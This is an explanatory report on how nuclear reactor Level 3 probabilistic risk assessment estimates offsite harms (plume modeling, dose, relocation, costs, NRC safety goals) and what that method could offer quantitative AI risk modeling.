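# Using reactor consequence analysis to estimate harms from AI failures

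## What a Level 3 risk assessment is and why it interests people who study AI risk

A Level 3 probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how accidents at a nuclear power plant could affect people, land and the economy outside the plant, and how often those effects could occur. It is the last of three stages in a reactor's PRA, a structured estimate of what can go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. PRA became prominent in the aerospace industry during the Apollo program, and the nuclear, chemical and waste industries later adopted it.

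People who study the risks of advanced AI have recently become interested in Level 3 risk assessment too. They can test what an AI model is able to do, but they mostly lack a way to use the results to estimate how much harm would occur and how often. Reactor analysts have worked on a roughly similar problem for fifty years.

So far the AI work adapts PRA in general, and no published work on AI appears to take Level 3 practice as its explicit model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization SaferAI, comes closest. It names Level 3 in a survey of how five industries model risk but does not build on it.

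### Three questions and a fourth

The usual definition of risk in this field comes from two consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, wrote that a risk analysis answers three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answer takes the form of a list. Each line holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk *R* is the whole list:

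R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick preferred to describe risk as "probability *and* consequence" because they thought the common definition, probability times consequence, was misleading. Suppose one accident has a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and kills one person, while another has a yearly chance of 1 in a million and kills 10,000. Multiplying gives 0.01 expected deaths a year for both, but hardly anyone would prepare for them in the same way.

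To show that difference, an analyst can sort the list by severity and add up the probabilities, starting with the worst scenario. The result is an exceedance curve, a graph of the probability (or frequency) of harm at least as large as each given size. In the made-up example, the curve starts at about 1 in 100 for one death or more and falls to 1 in a million for 10,000 or more. The expected value is only the mean of the distribution that the curve describes. Kaplan and Garrick argued for using a family of curves, because the analyst is unsure where the single curve lies.

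That last step has since become a separate question. In *Level 3 PRA Project*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, describes current practice and lists "How confident are we in the answers?" as a fourth question alongside the other three.

Reactor analysts try to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance. For example, nobody can know in advance which way the wind will blow on the day of an accident, and further study of the plant would not help, so analysts run the calculation for many kinds of weather. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more evidence could reduce. A particular containment building would fail at some actual pressure, for instance, but engineers have to infer that pressure from calculations and from tests on other structures.

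Kaplan and Garrick drew a closely related distinction between frequency and probability. They defined frequency as the outcome of repeated trials, even imagined ones, and probability as a measure of someone's state of knowledge. They connected the two with a lottery basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 means the degree of confidence a person has that a blind draw will produce a number no higher than 632. The person can then use the same scale for an event that has never happened. Some people complain that there is too little data to use probability, but Kaplan and Garrick argued that this is exactly when one needs it.

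AI risk models depend heavily on this argument. Touzet and colleagues describe the uncertainty about advanced AI as largely epistemic, since there is little historical data, outside researchers often cannot inspect the models, and even the developers have no blueprint of how a trained model reaches its outputs. A probability in such a model is legitimate on Kaplan and Garrick's terms, but it may be based almost entirely on what some group of people believed at the time. It should not be trusted in the same way as a pump failure rate calculated from decades of recorded failures.

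### Three levels, each feeding the next

A full reactor PRA runs in sequence, and the output of each level is an input to the next.

Level 1 starts from an initiating event such as a broken pipe or a loss of power. Analysts use event trees to trace what happens as each safety system and operator action succeeds or fails, and fault trees to find the combinations of smaller failures that could cause a given failure. This gives them a set of accident sequences that damage the reactor core, each with a frequency. The sum of these frequencies is the core damage frequency.

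Level 2 models what happens next to the damaged core and the containment building in those sequences. It produces the source term, which is the amount, type, timing and energy of the radioactive material released in an accident. There are far too many sequences to treat one by one, so analysts group those with similar releases into release categories.

Level 3 begins once the material is outside. The same release can cause very different amounts of harm depending on the weather, how many people live downwind, how quickly they leave and what the land is used for. Analysts use these factors to estimate early deaths and injuries, later cancers, and the costs of evacuation, relocation, lost property and decontamination. These estimates are conditional consequences, meaning the harm expected if a given release happens. Analysts then weight each one by the frequency of its release category to calculate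 the risk to the public.

Some figures from the NRC's latest study show what this last step adds. Cooper, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, analyzed a large earthquake at a site with two reactors, in which both reactors and their spent fuel pools release radioactive material. Two of their cases differ only in how long ago one of the reactors shut down for refueling:

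| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency, per year of reactor operation | 2.0 in a billion | 5.9 in a billion |
| Total dose to people within 50 miles, if it happens (person-rem) | 2.36 million | 1.08 million |
| Frequency times dose (person-rem per year) | 0.0047 | 0.0064 |

(A person-rem is a unit for radiation doses added up over a population. The bottom row is frequency multiplied by dose.) A Level 2 assessment would show that Case B is about three times as frequent, but not that Case A is more than twice as bad when it happens. Someone who looked only at the doses would worry more about Case A, even though Case B has the higher expected dose. Cooper and colleagues meant the exercise as a proof of concept and approximated the consequences by adding separate results for the reactors and the pools, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

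This is why the NRC says that only a Level 3 PRA can estimate risk to the public. It is also the only kind that can estimate the risks covered by the agency's two quantitative health objectives, which are numerical benchmarks from 1986 for the risk a plant adds to people living nearby.

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) reports that most countries require only Levels 1 and 2 in support of regulation, and that Level 3 is mainly a tool for emergency planning. Under this practice, core damage frequency and the frequency of large early releases serve as proxies for harm.

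### From the Reactor Safety Study to 2026

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) was the first large application of fault trees and event trees to a complex engineered system. Its curves compared deaths from reactor accidents with deaths from air crashes and dam failures, though a review committee later judged that the study had understated its uncertainty. In 1979, a chain of equipment failures and human errors damaged the core at Three Mile Island. Touzet and colleagues credit that accident with spreading the method, because the older analysis of a few fixed accidents had struggled to predict such interactions. In the next landmark study, NUREG-1150, the NRC assessed severe accidents at five American plants, from core damage to offsite consequences. It published a draft in February 1987 and the final version in 1990.

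After that the NRC sponsored no new Level 3 study for decades. In 2011 the Commission directed its staff to start one covering two reactors, their spent fuel pools and dry storage casks, under all operating modes and hazards. According to the NRC's *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 1)* (2026), the staff released 21 draft reports over several years and published the draft summary volume that completes the project for public comment in May 2026. The study models the plant as it stood in 2012. That description is still useful fourteen years later because reactors change slowly. AI models change too quickly for this, so AI researchers using similar methods would need to finish their assessments much sooner.

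### What capability tests leave open

AI developers have something like a safety limit. In their frontier safety frameworks, they name dangerous capabilities, set a threshold for each, and commit to precautions when a model reaches it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that these thresholds are set on what a model can do rather than on the risk itself.

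Kaplan and Garrick illustrated the same distinction with the ocean, which is a hazard, or source of danger. The risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in the *Queen Elizabeth*. A benchmark score describes the hazard but leaves out who would misuse the model, how often they would try, how well defended their targets are and how much damage a success would do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, warns that leaving these out can make an assessment too high or too low.

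Reactor regulation relies heavily on core damage frequency as a stand-in for harm, so it would be unfair to fault AI developers merely for using capability thresholds in the same way. However, analysts can use a Level 3 calculation to check how well core damage frequency tracks harm at a given plant, and they have no established equivalent for capability thresholds.

Lawmakers have also begun to define AI risk by the amount of harm. California's SB 53, as Jackson and colleagues summarize it, defines catastrophic risk by reference to events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" risk modeling but doesn't define the term. Murray and colleagues give an example of the kind of statement that would meet such demands: a model that scores above some level on a benchmark implies, with 90%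 confidence, expected damage of more than $1 billion a year. People can publicly check such a claim against yearly damage figures, while a prediction of "significant" harm is almost impossible to disprove. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damages and the figures don't move, its makers know they have something to fix.

Several groups have tried to produce estimates of this sort:

- Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a framework and workbook, "PRA for AI", that leads an assessor from the properties of an AI system to harms in society and records likelihood and severity in broad bands instead of exact figures.
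- SaferAI's risk models, which Murray and colleagues set out in December 2025, multiply how often a harmful sequence of events begins, how likely it is to run to completion and how much damage it then does. Their main application is to cyberattacks, where they estimate uplift, the increase in risk attributed to the use of AI compared with a baseline without it.
- *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) turns the capability level of one Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, into additional harm per year and compares the result with a $1 billion benchmark.

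Other researchers ask people to estimate the risks instead of modeling them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) in May and June 2026. They thought it more likely than not that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people by 2050. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the probability of several levels of severity for each of 24 kinds of risk. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years. Catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

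Language models can now make the forecasts too. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) used panels of language models to replace the human experts who normally supply numbers to a risk model, a job that took several hundred people for NUREG-1150. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the models' answers cluster around 10%, while the middle 90% of answers from 1,321 AI researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. The models may agree only because they learned from similar text.

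In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, a forecast of at least 50 deaths by 2050 is one point on an exceedance curve, without a list of scenarios to explain it. It can be a good forecast, but it doesn't show which scenario contributes most to the number or what would lower it.

The structured models have scenarios, but their reactor methods come mostly from the early part of the chain. Jackson and colleagues name the fault and event trees of the 1975 study as their inspiration. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate PRA with a nuclear plant example that ends at core damage, which is Level 1. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes harm to workers onsite from harm to nearby cities, then turns to risk matrices, which are grids that sort dangers by likelihood and severity. SaferAI's equation includes damage, but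 as a single factor. For a reactor, that factor requires a separate calculation using weather records, population maps and evacuation models.

A calculation like that may not be possible for AI. Classical PRA assumes that analysts can identify most failure modes in advance, and Jackson and colleagues think this assumption is a poor fit for AI systems that operate in open-ended settings. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modeling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online discussion of SaferAI's cyber models, a reader objected that cyberattacks and loss of control over AI are both very different from the nuclear case. The modeler who replied agreed about loss of control but was less sure about cyberattacks.

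## How a reactor consequence analysis is done, step by step

Reactor analysts use a computer code to estimate the harm from a release. The NRC's code is MACCS, the MELCOR Accident Consequence Code System, which Sandia National Laboratories develops for the agency. According to the NRC's original manual, MACCS models how material travels through the air, what authorities do to protect people, how doses build up, how the accident affects people's health and what it costs.

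MACCS is for risk analysts who want to estimate the average harm from a possible release, and the spread around that average, across all the weather the site might have on the day of the release. Waters, Hanna and colleagues, who studied uncertainty in its results, note that the code is not meant for predicting the consequences of a real release. It is therefore not a tool for emergency crews, who know which way the wind is blowing and need to know which towns to warn.

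### Out of the plant and onto the ground

The first input is a source term for each release category. Analysts pick one simulated accident to represent the category and record how much radioactive material it releases, when, at what height, and with how much heat, because a hot plume rises. Ball also lists the radioactive inventory at the start of the accident and describes the path the release takes in the Level 2 volume of *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*. Nearly all of this information comes from simulations of melting fuel and failing containments, since only a few real accidents have provided measurements.

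The timing of a release can matter as much as its size. In the earthquake scenario that Cooper and colleagues analyzed, iodine starts to escape after 18 hours if the containment never seals properly, but after 158 hours if the containment holds at first and fails late. The extra days give residents more time to leave and operators more time to intervene.

The analyst also has to decide when to stop the simulation. Sancaktar, Ball and colleagues (2023), in the overview volume of the same NRC series, simulated seven days of each accident and gave operators no credit for longer-term recovery, such as restoring electrical power. When they stopped after about two days, the estimated cancer risk fell to roughly a third of the seven-day figure. Choosing when to stop is in practice a judgment about whether somebody would get the accident under control by the third day.

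Analysts next choose the weather conditions for the release. A year of hourly records from the site gives 8,760 possible start times. Analysts can run all of them, but they often sort the hours by wind speed, turbulence and rain and then sample from each group so that rare conditions are included. Rain usually falls less than 10% of the time, so a small random sample could miss it. But rain strips material out of a plume quickly, and a shower over a town can leave much more on the ground there than a dry wind would. With either method, analysts assume that the recorded weather resembles the weather in the year of the accident.

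Haskin, Ding and colleagues converted MACCS to handle hazardous chemicals and used the same hourly sampling in *Modeling Acute Health Risks Associated with Accidental Releases of Toxic Gases*. So the procedure can be used for hazards other than radiation, although their version still required a plume.

For each weather sample, the code then carries the plume downwind. MACCS uses a Gaussian plume model, in which material spreads sideways and vertically in the shape of a bell curve. The textbook formula for the concentration *C* in the air at ground level is:

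C = Q / (π · u · σy · σz) × exp(−y² / 2σy²) × exp(−H² / 2σz²)

*Q* is the rate of release, *u* is the wind speed, *y* is the sideways distance from the center of the plume, and *H* is the plume's height. The two σ terms describe how wide and how deep the plume is. They grow with distance downwind, and faster in turbulent air. Doubling the wind speed halves the concentration if everything else stays the same.

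The model's weak point is its assumption that each section of the plume travels in a straight line, in the direction the wind was blowing when that section left the plant. Winds turn, especially near coasts and in valleys. Averaging over many weather samples cancels part of this error, because a plume that should have curved north in one run may offset one that should have curved south in another. Averaging does not correct the error from a sea breeze that turns the same way every afternoon. Recent versions of MACCS let analysts use HYSPLIT, a model that follows material through changing winds.

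The plume also loses material as it travels. Rain washes some of it out, and some settles in dry air at a rate equal to the concentration times a "deposition velocity". The consulting firm RAC checked the default deposition velocity for a safety analysis of a waste treatment plant at the Hanford site and concluded that it was too high. A value that is too high removes material early and leaves less in the air for people farther away to breathe. RAC also found that cautious assumptions elsewhere in the transport model more than made up for this, so the calculated doses were still on the safe side, but the errors might not offset each other in the same way at a different site.

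### Doses, and what people do to avoid them

MACCS divides the area around the plant into rings and compass sectors and calculates a dose for each cell. People receive radiation from the passing cloud, from the air they breathe, from contaminated ground and later from food and water. MACCS converts concentration to dose separately for each route, with a reduction for time spent indoors. Census data provide the number of residents in each cell. The Department of Energy's guidance on MACCS has separate blocks of inputs for population, shielding, evacuation, and sheltering and relocation, so an analyst can change one and see how much the result changes.

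Residents move while the plume passes, so analysts divide them into groups that leave at different times and speeds, usually including a small group that never leaves. Analysts base these groups mainly on studies of how long it would take to clear the local roads.

In Cooper and colleagues' earthquake scenario, authorities declare a general emergency after 3 hours. They take another 45 minutes to notify residents, who then need 8¾ hours to leave the emergency planning zone, which in the United States extends about 10 miles from a plant. Residents who leave on schedule are therefore out of the zone by 12½ hours, before the earliest release from the reactors at 18 hours.

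Long warning times like this are the main reason Sancaktar and colleagues found almost no risk of early death. For one reactor at power, they estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year of operation. Most of that risk comes from accidents in which coolant escapes through pipes that bypass the containment. The result depends on the roads being usable, which is doubtful after a large earthquake. Cooper and colleagues took their reactor consequences from runs that assumed a degraded evacuation, but they applied the same evacuation model to earthquakes of every size.

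People who cannot leave in time can shelter indoors, where walls block part of the radiation. Over the following months and years the main protection is relocation, meaning that authorities move people off contaminated land and keep them away until the projected dose falls below a limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines, for example, recommend relocation when people would otherwise receive 2 rem or more in the first year, or 0.5 rem in any later year. (A rem is a unit of dose to one person.)

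For cancer risk, this limit may be the most important choice in the analysis. Sancaktar and colleagues trace the later cancer deaths in their results to people who move back and live for years on land with some contamination left. A stricter limit would mean fewer cancers but would keep more people from their homes for longer. The estimated harm therefore depends partly on a forecast of what officials would decide.

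Cooper and colleagues' figures for the spent fuel pools suggest that relocation strongly affects the results. The larger release gives the population within 50 miles four times the total dose of the smaller one (1.7 million person-rem against 420,000), but the risk of fatal cancer for an average person within 10 miles is only 1.6 times as high. This is probably because authorities keep people off the most contaminated land in both cases, so the dose to people living within 10 miles depends more on the dose limit than on the size of the release.

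### From dose to deaths

Very high doses can kill within weeks by destroying bone marrow or damaging the lungs or gut. For these early deaths MACCS uses a threshold, below which nobody dies, and above it a steep curve. The standard form is:

probability of death = 1 − exp[−ln 2 × (D / D₅₀)^β]

*D* is the dose to the organ, *D₅₀* is the dose that kills half of the people who receive it and *β* sets the steepness of the curve. If *β* is 5, a dose of half *D₅₀* kills about 2% of people and a dose of one and a half times *D₅₀* kills more than 99%, so a modest error in the dose can greatly change the estimated number of early deaths. The evidence for the curve comes from accident victims, radiotherapy patients and animal experiments.

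For cancers that appear years later, analysts normally use a different rule, the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, in which the added risk of cancer is proportional to dose all the way down to zero. The predicted number of cancers therefore depends only on the population's total dose. Ten thousand people who receive 1 rem each have a total dose of 10,000 person-rem, as do a million people who receive 0.01 rem each, so the model predicts the same number of deaths in both groups. If doses below 0.1 rem were harmless, the second group would have no deaths from the radiation.

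The data come mostly from atomic bomb survivors and other groups with fairly high doses. The NRC rulemaking document *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* cites the International Commission on Radiological Protection's finding that cancer deaths among the survivors rise in proportion to dose down to about 10 rad (roughly 10 rem for this kind of radiation). Below that, ordinary variation in cancer rates hides any effect. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway. In the worst of the eight release categories that Cooper and colleagues studied, the model adds 0.2 percentage points to that risk for an average person within 10 miles. Sancaktar and colleagues do not expect the extra cancers in their study to be statistically detectable.

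It would therefore be hard to check this part of the estimate, even after an accident, though the cancers could still happen. Sancaktar and colleagues also tried ignoring doses below a cutoff, and the results suggested that the cancer risk could be significantly lower.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider its reliance on the LNT model and on the related rule that licensees keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) (Executive Order 14300). The NRC published a proposed rule in response on July 15, 2026. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it would be the agency's biggest revision of radiation protection standards since 1991.

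The proposal keeps the linear model. The NRC found no alternative that had scientific consensus and was ready for use in regulation. It also considered basing its limits on a threshold for cancer but found no agreement that one exists. It cited a 2020 analysis that concluded any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem.

The NRC wants to drop ALARA. It argues that licensees and inspectors have come to treat the rule as requiring ever lower doses, whatever the cost. The dose limits for workers and the public would not change, and licensees would have to take specified precautions as doses approach them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), accuses the agency of giving in to political pressure while confirming the science behind LNT. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the agency was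 "just removing the ambiguity", as McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*.

A timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gives December 31, 2026 as the planned date for the final rule, which had apparently not come out by early December. Little seems likely to change for Level 3 analysts, because the proposal deals with radiation protection standards and contains no threshold that they could use in MACCS instead.

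### Costs

The last part of the calculation adds up the economic costs of the disruption, which include housing evacuated and relocated people, lost income, discarded crops, decontamination and property that people cannot use. MACCS calculates these from regional statistics on property values, farm output and income, and from estimates of the cost of cleaning different kinds of land.

For each contaminated area, the code compares the cost of decontamination with the value of the property, and counts the property as lost if decontamination would cost more. The estimated economic loss therefore depends heavily on the assumed cost and effectiveness of decontamination. The relocation limit matters here too. Sancaktar and colleagues found that the economic impact comes largely from the same long-term protective measures that limit the cancer risk, so an analyst who reports only deaths would leave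 out most of the cost of preventing them.

### Adding up the risk

At this point the analyst has a consequence for every release category under every weather sample. Averaging over the weather gives one conditional consequence per category. The risk is then the sum over all the categories:

R = Σ fₖ × Cₖ

Here *fₖ* is the frequency of release category *k*, from Levels 1 and 2, and *Cₖ* is that category's average consequence, from Level 3. The analyst repeats the sum for each kind of harm, such as cancer deaths, total dose or cost.

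Cooper and colleagues published enough numbers for a reader to redo the sum. Their earthquake example has eight combined release categories, which they selected from a much larger set. The categories differ in how the reactor containments fail, how badly the earthquake damages the pools and how soon the pools release material.

The consequence here is the individual latent fatality risk, which is the chance that an average person within 10 miles dies of a cancer caused by the release. In the first category, the reactors contribute 9.54E-04 and the pools 1.20E-03, which add up to 2.15E-03, or about 1 in 470. (The notation 2.15E-03 means 2.15 × 10⁻³.) The frequency of that category is 6.65E-10 per year of reactor operation. The last column below is simple multiplication:

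| Reactor containments | Pool damage state | Pool release starts | Frequency (per year) | Cancer death risk if it happens | Frequency times risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail to seal | 5 | 60 hours | 6.65E-10 | 2.15E-03 | 1.43E-12 |
| Both fail to seal | 5 | 153 hours | 1.97E-09 | 1.71E-03 | 3.37E-12 |
| One fails late, one after a gas burn | 5 | 60 hours | 1.29E-09 | 2.10E-03 | 2.71E-12 |
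| One fails late, one after a gas burn | 5 | 153 hours | 3.82E-09 | 1.66E-03 | 6.34E-12 |
| Both fail to seal | 6 | 60 hours | 1.99E-09 | 2.15E-03 | 4.28E-12 |
| Both fail to seal | 6 | 153 hours | 5.90E-09 | 1.71E-03 | 1.01E-11 |
| One fails late, one after a gas burn | 6 | 60 hours | 3.88E-09 | 2.10E-03 | 8.15E-12 |
| One fails late, one after a gas burn | 6 | 153 hours | 1.15E-08 | 1.66E-03 | 1.91E-11 |
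| **Total** | | | **3.10E-08** | | **5.55E-11** |

The total matches the 5.55E-11 per year that Cooper and colleagues report. An average person within 10 miles therefore has about a 1 in 18 billion chance per year of dying of cancer caused by this group of accidents. The same sum with total dose instead of cancer risk gives 0.041 person-rem per year, which also matches the reported value.

The last category contributes about a third of the total because it is the most frequent, even though its consequence for an average resident is tied for the lowest in the table. The frequencies differ by up to a factor of 17 and the consequences by only up to a factor of 1.3, so almost all of the variation in this example comes from Levels 1 and 2. An analyst with limited time would do better to check the frequencies than to refine the plume model.

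Reproducing a sum confirms the arithmetic, but not that the frequencies are right or that adding the reactor and pool results was a good approximation.

### What the NRC found for the whole site

The eight categories are a very small part of the NRC's project. Cooper and colleagues also summarize its main results:

| Source of risk | Release frequency (per year) | Individual latent fatality risk, 0–10 miles (per year) | Total dose, 0–50 miles (person-rem per year) | Economic cost, 0–50 miles (2015 dollars per year) |
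|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor at power, all hazards | 1.6E-04 | 6.4E-08 | 27 | 230,000 |
| One reactor at power, internal events and floods only | 6.9E-05 | 2.5E-08 | 9.9 | 80,000 |
| One reactor at low power or shut down, internal events only | 4.7E-05 | 1.4E-08 | 9.7 | 150,000 |
| Spent fuel pools, all hazards | 5.8E-07 | 6.3E-10 | 0.52 | 8,400 |
| Both reactors and the pools together, one size of earthquake | 3.1E-08 | 5.55E-11 | 0.041 | 589 |

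The first row is the main result. "All hazards" covers equipment failures and other internal events, floods and fires inside the plant, earthquakes, and high winds. Together they give an average person within 10 miles about a 1 in 16 million chance of a fatal cancer for each year the reactor runs, which is well within the NRC's health objective.

The cost of $230,000 a year is an average over a very long time, not an actual yearly bill. Dividing each figure in the row by the release frequency gives the harm from an average release: a cancer death risk of about 1 in 2,500 for a person within 10 miles, a total dose of about 170,000 person-rem and a cost of about $1.4 billion.

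The at-power rows are per reactor-critical-year, which is a full year of the reactor running. Cooper and colleagues multiply by 0.93 to convert them to calendar years, because the plant is shut down for part of the year. The shutdown row then has to be counted separately, and covers a narrower set of hazards. The second row is part of the first, so adding up the whole table would count some accidents twice.

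The release frequency in the first row is slightly higher than the frequency of core damage from all hazards, which Sancaktar and colleagues put at 1.5E-04, even though core damage causes the releases. They explain that the Level 2 calculation inflates frequencies when many components have a high probability of failing, as they do in fires and earthquakes. For earthquakes alone, the calculated release frequency is more than a third higher than the core damage frequency. The effect on the total is small, but it shows that even a mature method can produce results that can't be literally true.

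The NRC froze its description of the plant in 2012, so the main results leave out safety equipment that the owner added later. This includes better seals on the reactor coolant pumps and FLEX, the industry's program of portable pumps, generators and other backup equipment. Cooper and colleagues report that counting these changes lowers the release frequency for one reactor from 1.6E-04 to 1.0E-04 per reactor-critical-year. Sancaktar and colleagues estimated the effect on cancer risk (their 2023 draft has a total of 6.5E-08 where the later paper has 6.4E-08):

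| Hazard | Cancer death risk, plant as of 2012 | Cancer death risk with later equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Internal events and floods | 2.6E-08 | 9.7E-09 |
| Internal fires | 2.5E-08 | 2.2E-08 |
| Earthquakes | 7.7E-09 | 6.2E-09 |
| High winds | 6.3E-09 | 2.4E-09 |
| Total | 6.5E-08 | 4.0E-08 |

The total risk falls by more than a third, and the ranking of its sources changes. In the 2012 plant, internal events and fires contribute about equally to the risk. With the newer equipment, fires account for more than half of it, because the equipment helps most when the plant loses electrical power and because Sancaktar and colleagues assumed it would work less reliably in a fire. A manager who used the 2012 results to decide what to fix next could easily choose the wrong problem.

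The NRC (2022) also excluded terrorism and sabotage from the project, so these frequencies don't include deliberate releases. Deliberate harm is the central case in SaferAI's models of cyberattacks.

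## Choosing what harm to measure and what limit to compare it with

Cooper and colleagues report the cancer risk to an average person within 10 miles of the plant because the NRC has a benchmark for that distance. Reactor analysts generally know what their calculation has to produce before they run it, because a regulator has already decided which harms to count and how much of each to tolerate. Most people who model AI risk have no such limit and have had to choose their own measures of harm.

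### The two health objectives

The NRC set its safety goals in 1986 on the principle that living near a nuclear plant should add very little to the risks people already face. In the two quantitative health objectives, "very little" means one tenth of one percent. For early death, the objective is 0.1% of the risk of dying in other kinds of accident. For cancer, it is 0.1% of the risk of dying of cancer from all other causes. Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026), in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, list the yearly limits that analysts generally use, and the arithmetic behind them is short:

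early death: 0.001 × 5E-04 = 5E-07 per year

cancer death: 0.001 × 2E-03 = 2E-06 per year

The published limits imply the background risks used here, which are about 1 in 2,000 a year for a fatal accident and 1 in 500 a year for a fatal cancer.

The first objective applies to people within one mile of the edge of the plant's exclusion area, and the second to people within ten miles of the site. A larger circle lowers the average risk because it includes more people who live far from the plant. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a 1983 NRC document that used 50 miles for the wider population. That version would probably have been easier for a plant to meet.

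The Level 3 project's main result for cancer was 6.4E-08 per year for one reactor at power under all hazards, which is about 3% of the objective. Doubling that figure to account for the site's second reactor would give about 6%. The margin is far wider for early death, where the limit is at least 500,000 times Sancaktar and colleagues' figure of less than one in a trillion.

The same plant does worse on a surrogate measure, the frequency of core damage. The NRC mostly uses the health objectives as a basis for surrogates like this one, and Gordon and colleagues list a US objective of 1E-04 per reactor-year for core damage. Sancaktar and colleagues estimated 1.5E-04 for the plant as it stood in 2012, so it misses that objective even though it meets the cancer objective by a factor of 30. A surrogate has to work for plants with weaker containments and more neighbors, so it will be too strict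 for some others. The NRC recently adopted a licensing approach that uses Level 3 measures and applies to any type of reactor.

Both objectives count only deaths, and only as the risk to an average individual. A plant outside a city and a plant in a desert can have the same average risk, although an accident at the first would kill far more people. Neither objective covers people who lose their homes, land that nobody can farm or the cost of cleaning up. In the Level 3 project, an average release would cost about $1.4 billion within 50 miles, but neither objective sets a limit to compare that with. Relocation makes this omission worse, because moving more people out of their homes can make a plant look safer by the cancer objective.

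Canada's regulator comes closer to counting displacement. Its objectives for new plants are that releases requiring long-term relocation should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, and releases requiring temporary evacuation less than once in 100,000. Each objective also has an equivalent stated as an amount of radioactive material released. The objectives don't account for how many people are displaced, so a release that displaces 500 people counts the same as one that displaces 500,000.

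### Limits in other countries

Gordon and colleagues summarize a survey of more than twenty national organizations by a working group of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Most of the numerical criteria concern core damage or large releases. The regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria at all. Only four countries appear in the list of Level 3 criteria:

| Country | Yearly risk of death to one person | Yearly frequency of an accident with many deaths |
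|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1E-06 | 1E-03 / n², for n deaths (n above 10) |
| South Korea | 5E-07 early, 1E-06 later | None listed |
| United Kingdom | 1E-04 and 1E-06 | 1E-05 and 1E-07, for 100 deaths |
| United States | 5E-07 early, 2E-06 cancer | None listed |

The British regulator uses each pair of figures as targets. New facilities should at least meet the first figure. Once a facility is below the second, the regulator will generally not spend its own time pressing for improvements.

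The Dutch rule for large accidents in effect limits the whole exceedance curve. An accident that kills 100 people may happen at most once in 10 million years, and one that kills 1,000 at most once in a billion years, so the allowed frequency falls a hundredfold when deaths rise tenfold. A limit on expected deaths could not restrict large accidents in this way. However, the Dutch rule counts only deaths from high doses, so it ignores the later cancers that make up nearly all of the deaths in the NRC's study.

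The Netherlands also sets dose limits for people under 16 at 40% of the adult limits. Most of the AI measures below do not distinguish between victims.

### How AI researchers grade harm

The "PRA for AI" workbook sorts outcomes into six severity levels. Wisakanto and colleagues define each level for deaths, money, lost jobs, environmental damage and several other kinds of harm, and they give familiar events as reference points:

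| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion (probably $400 billion) | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
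| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Nuclear war between major powers |

The death thresholds come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, starting at 21. Multiplying 21 by the next number, 34, gives 714, which rounds to 700. Multiplying that by 55 gives about 40,000, and so on. Wisakanto and colleagues chose a sequence that grows this fast because they expect some AI harms to cascade through society. That is a reason to space the levels widely, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should be 700 deaths instead of 500 or 1,000.

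They then converted deaths into equivalent amounts of other harms, so the table implies a dollar value per death. At levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, that value is $10 million. The printed starting point for level 4, $40 billion, looks like a mistake, because the same value per death would give $400 billion and one of their examples at that level involves losses equivalent to $500 billion. At level 6 the value drops to $800,000 per death, perhaps because 500 million deaths at $10 million each would come to more money than exists.

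At the first four levels in the table, roughly 300 people out of work for a year count as much as one death. (The figure for level 5, 15,000 people, is lower than the one for level 3 and must be another slip.) Many people would reject that rate, but because it is in the table, they can replace it and see which scenarios change level.

The scale has no limit attached. Wisakanto and colleagues expect decision makers to weigh the results against acceptance criteria that come from somewhere else.

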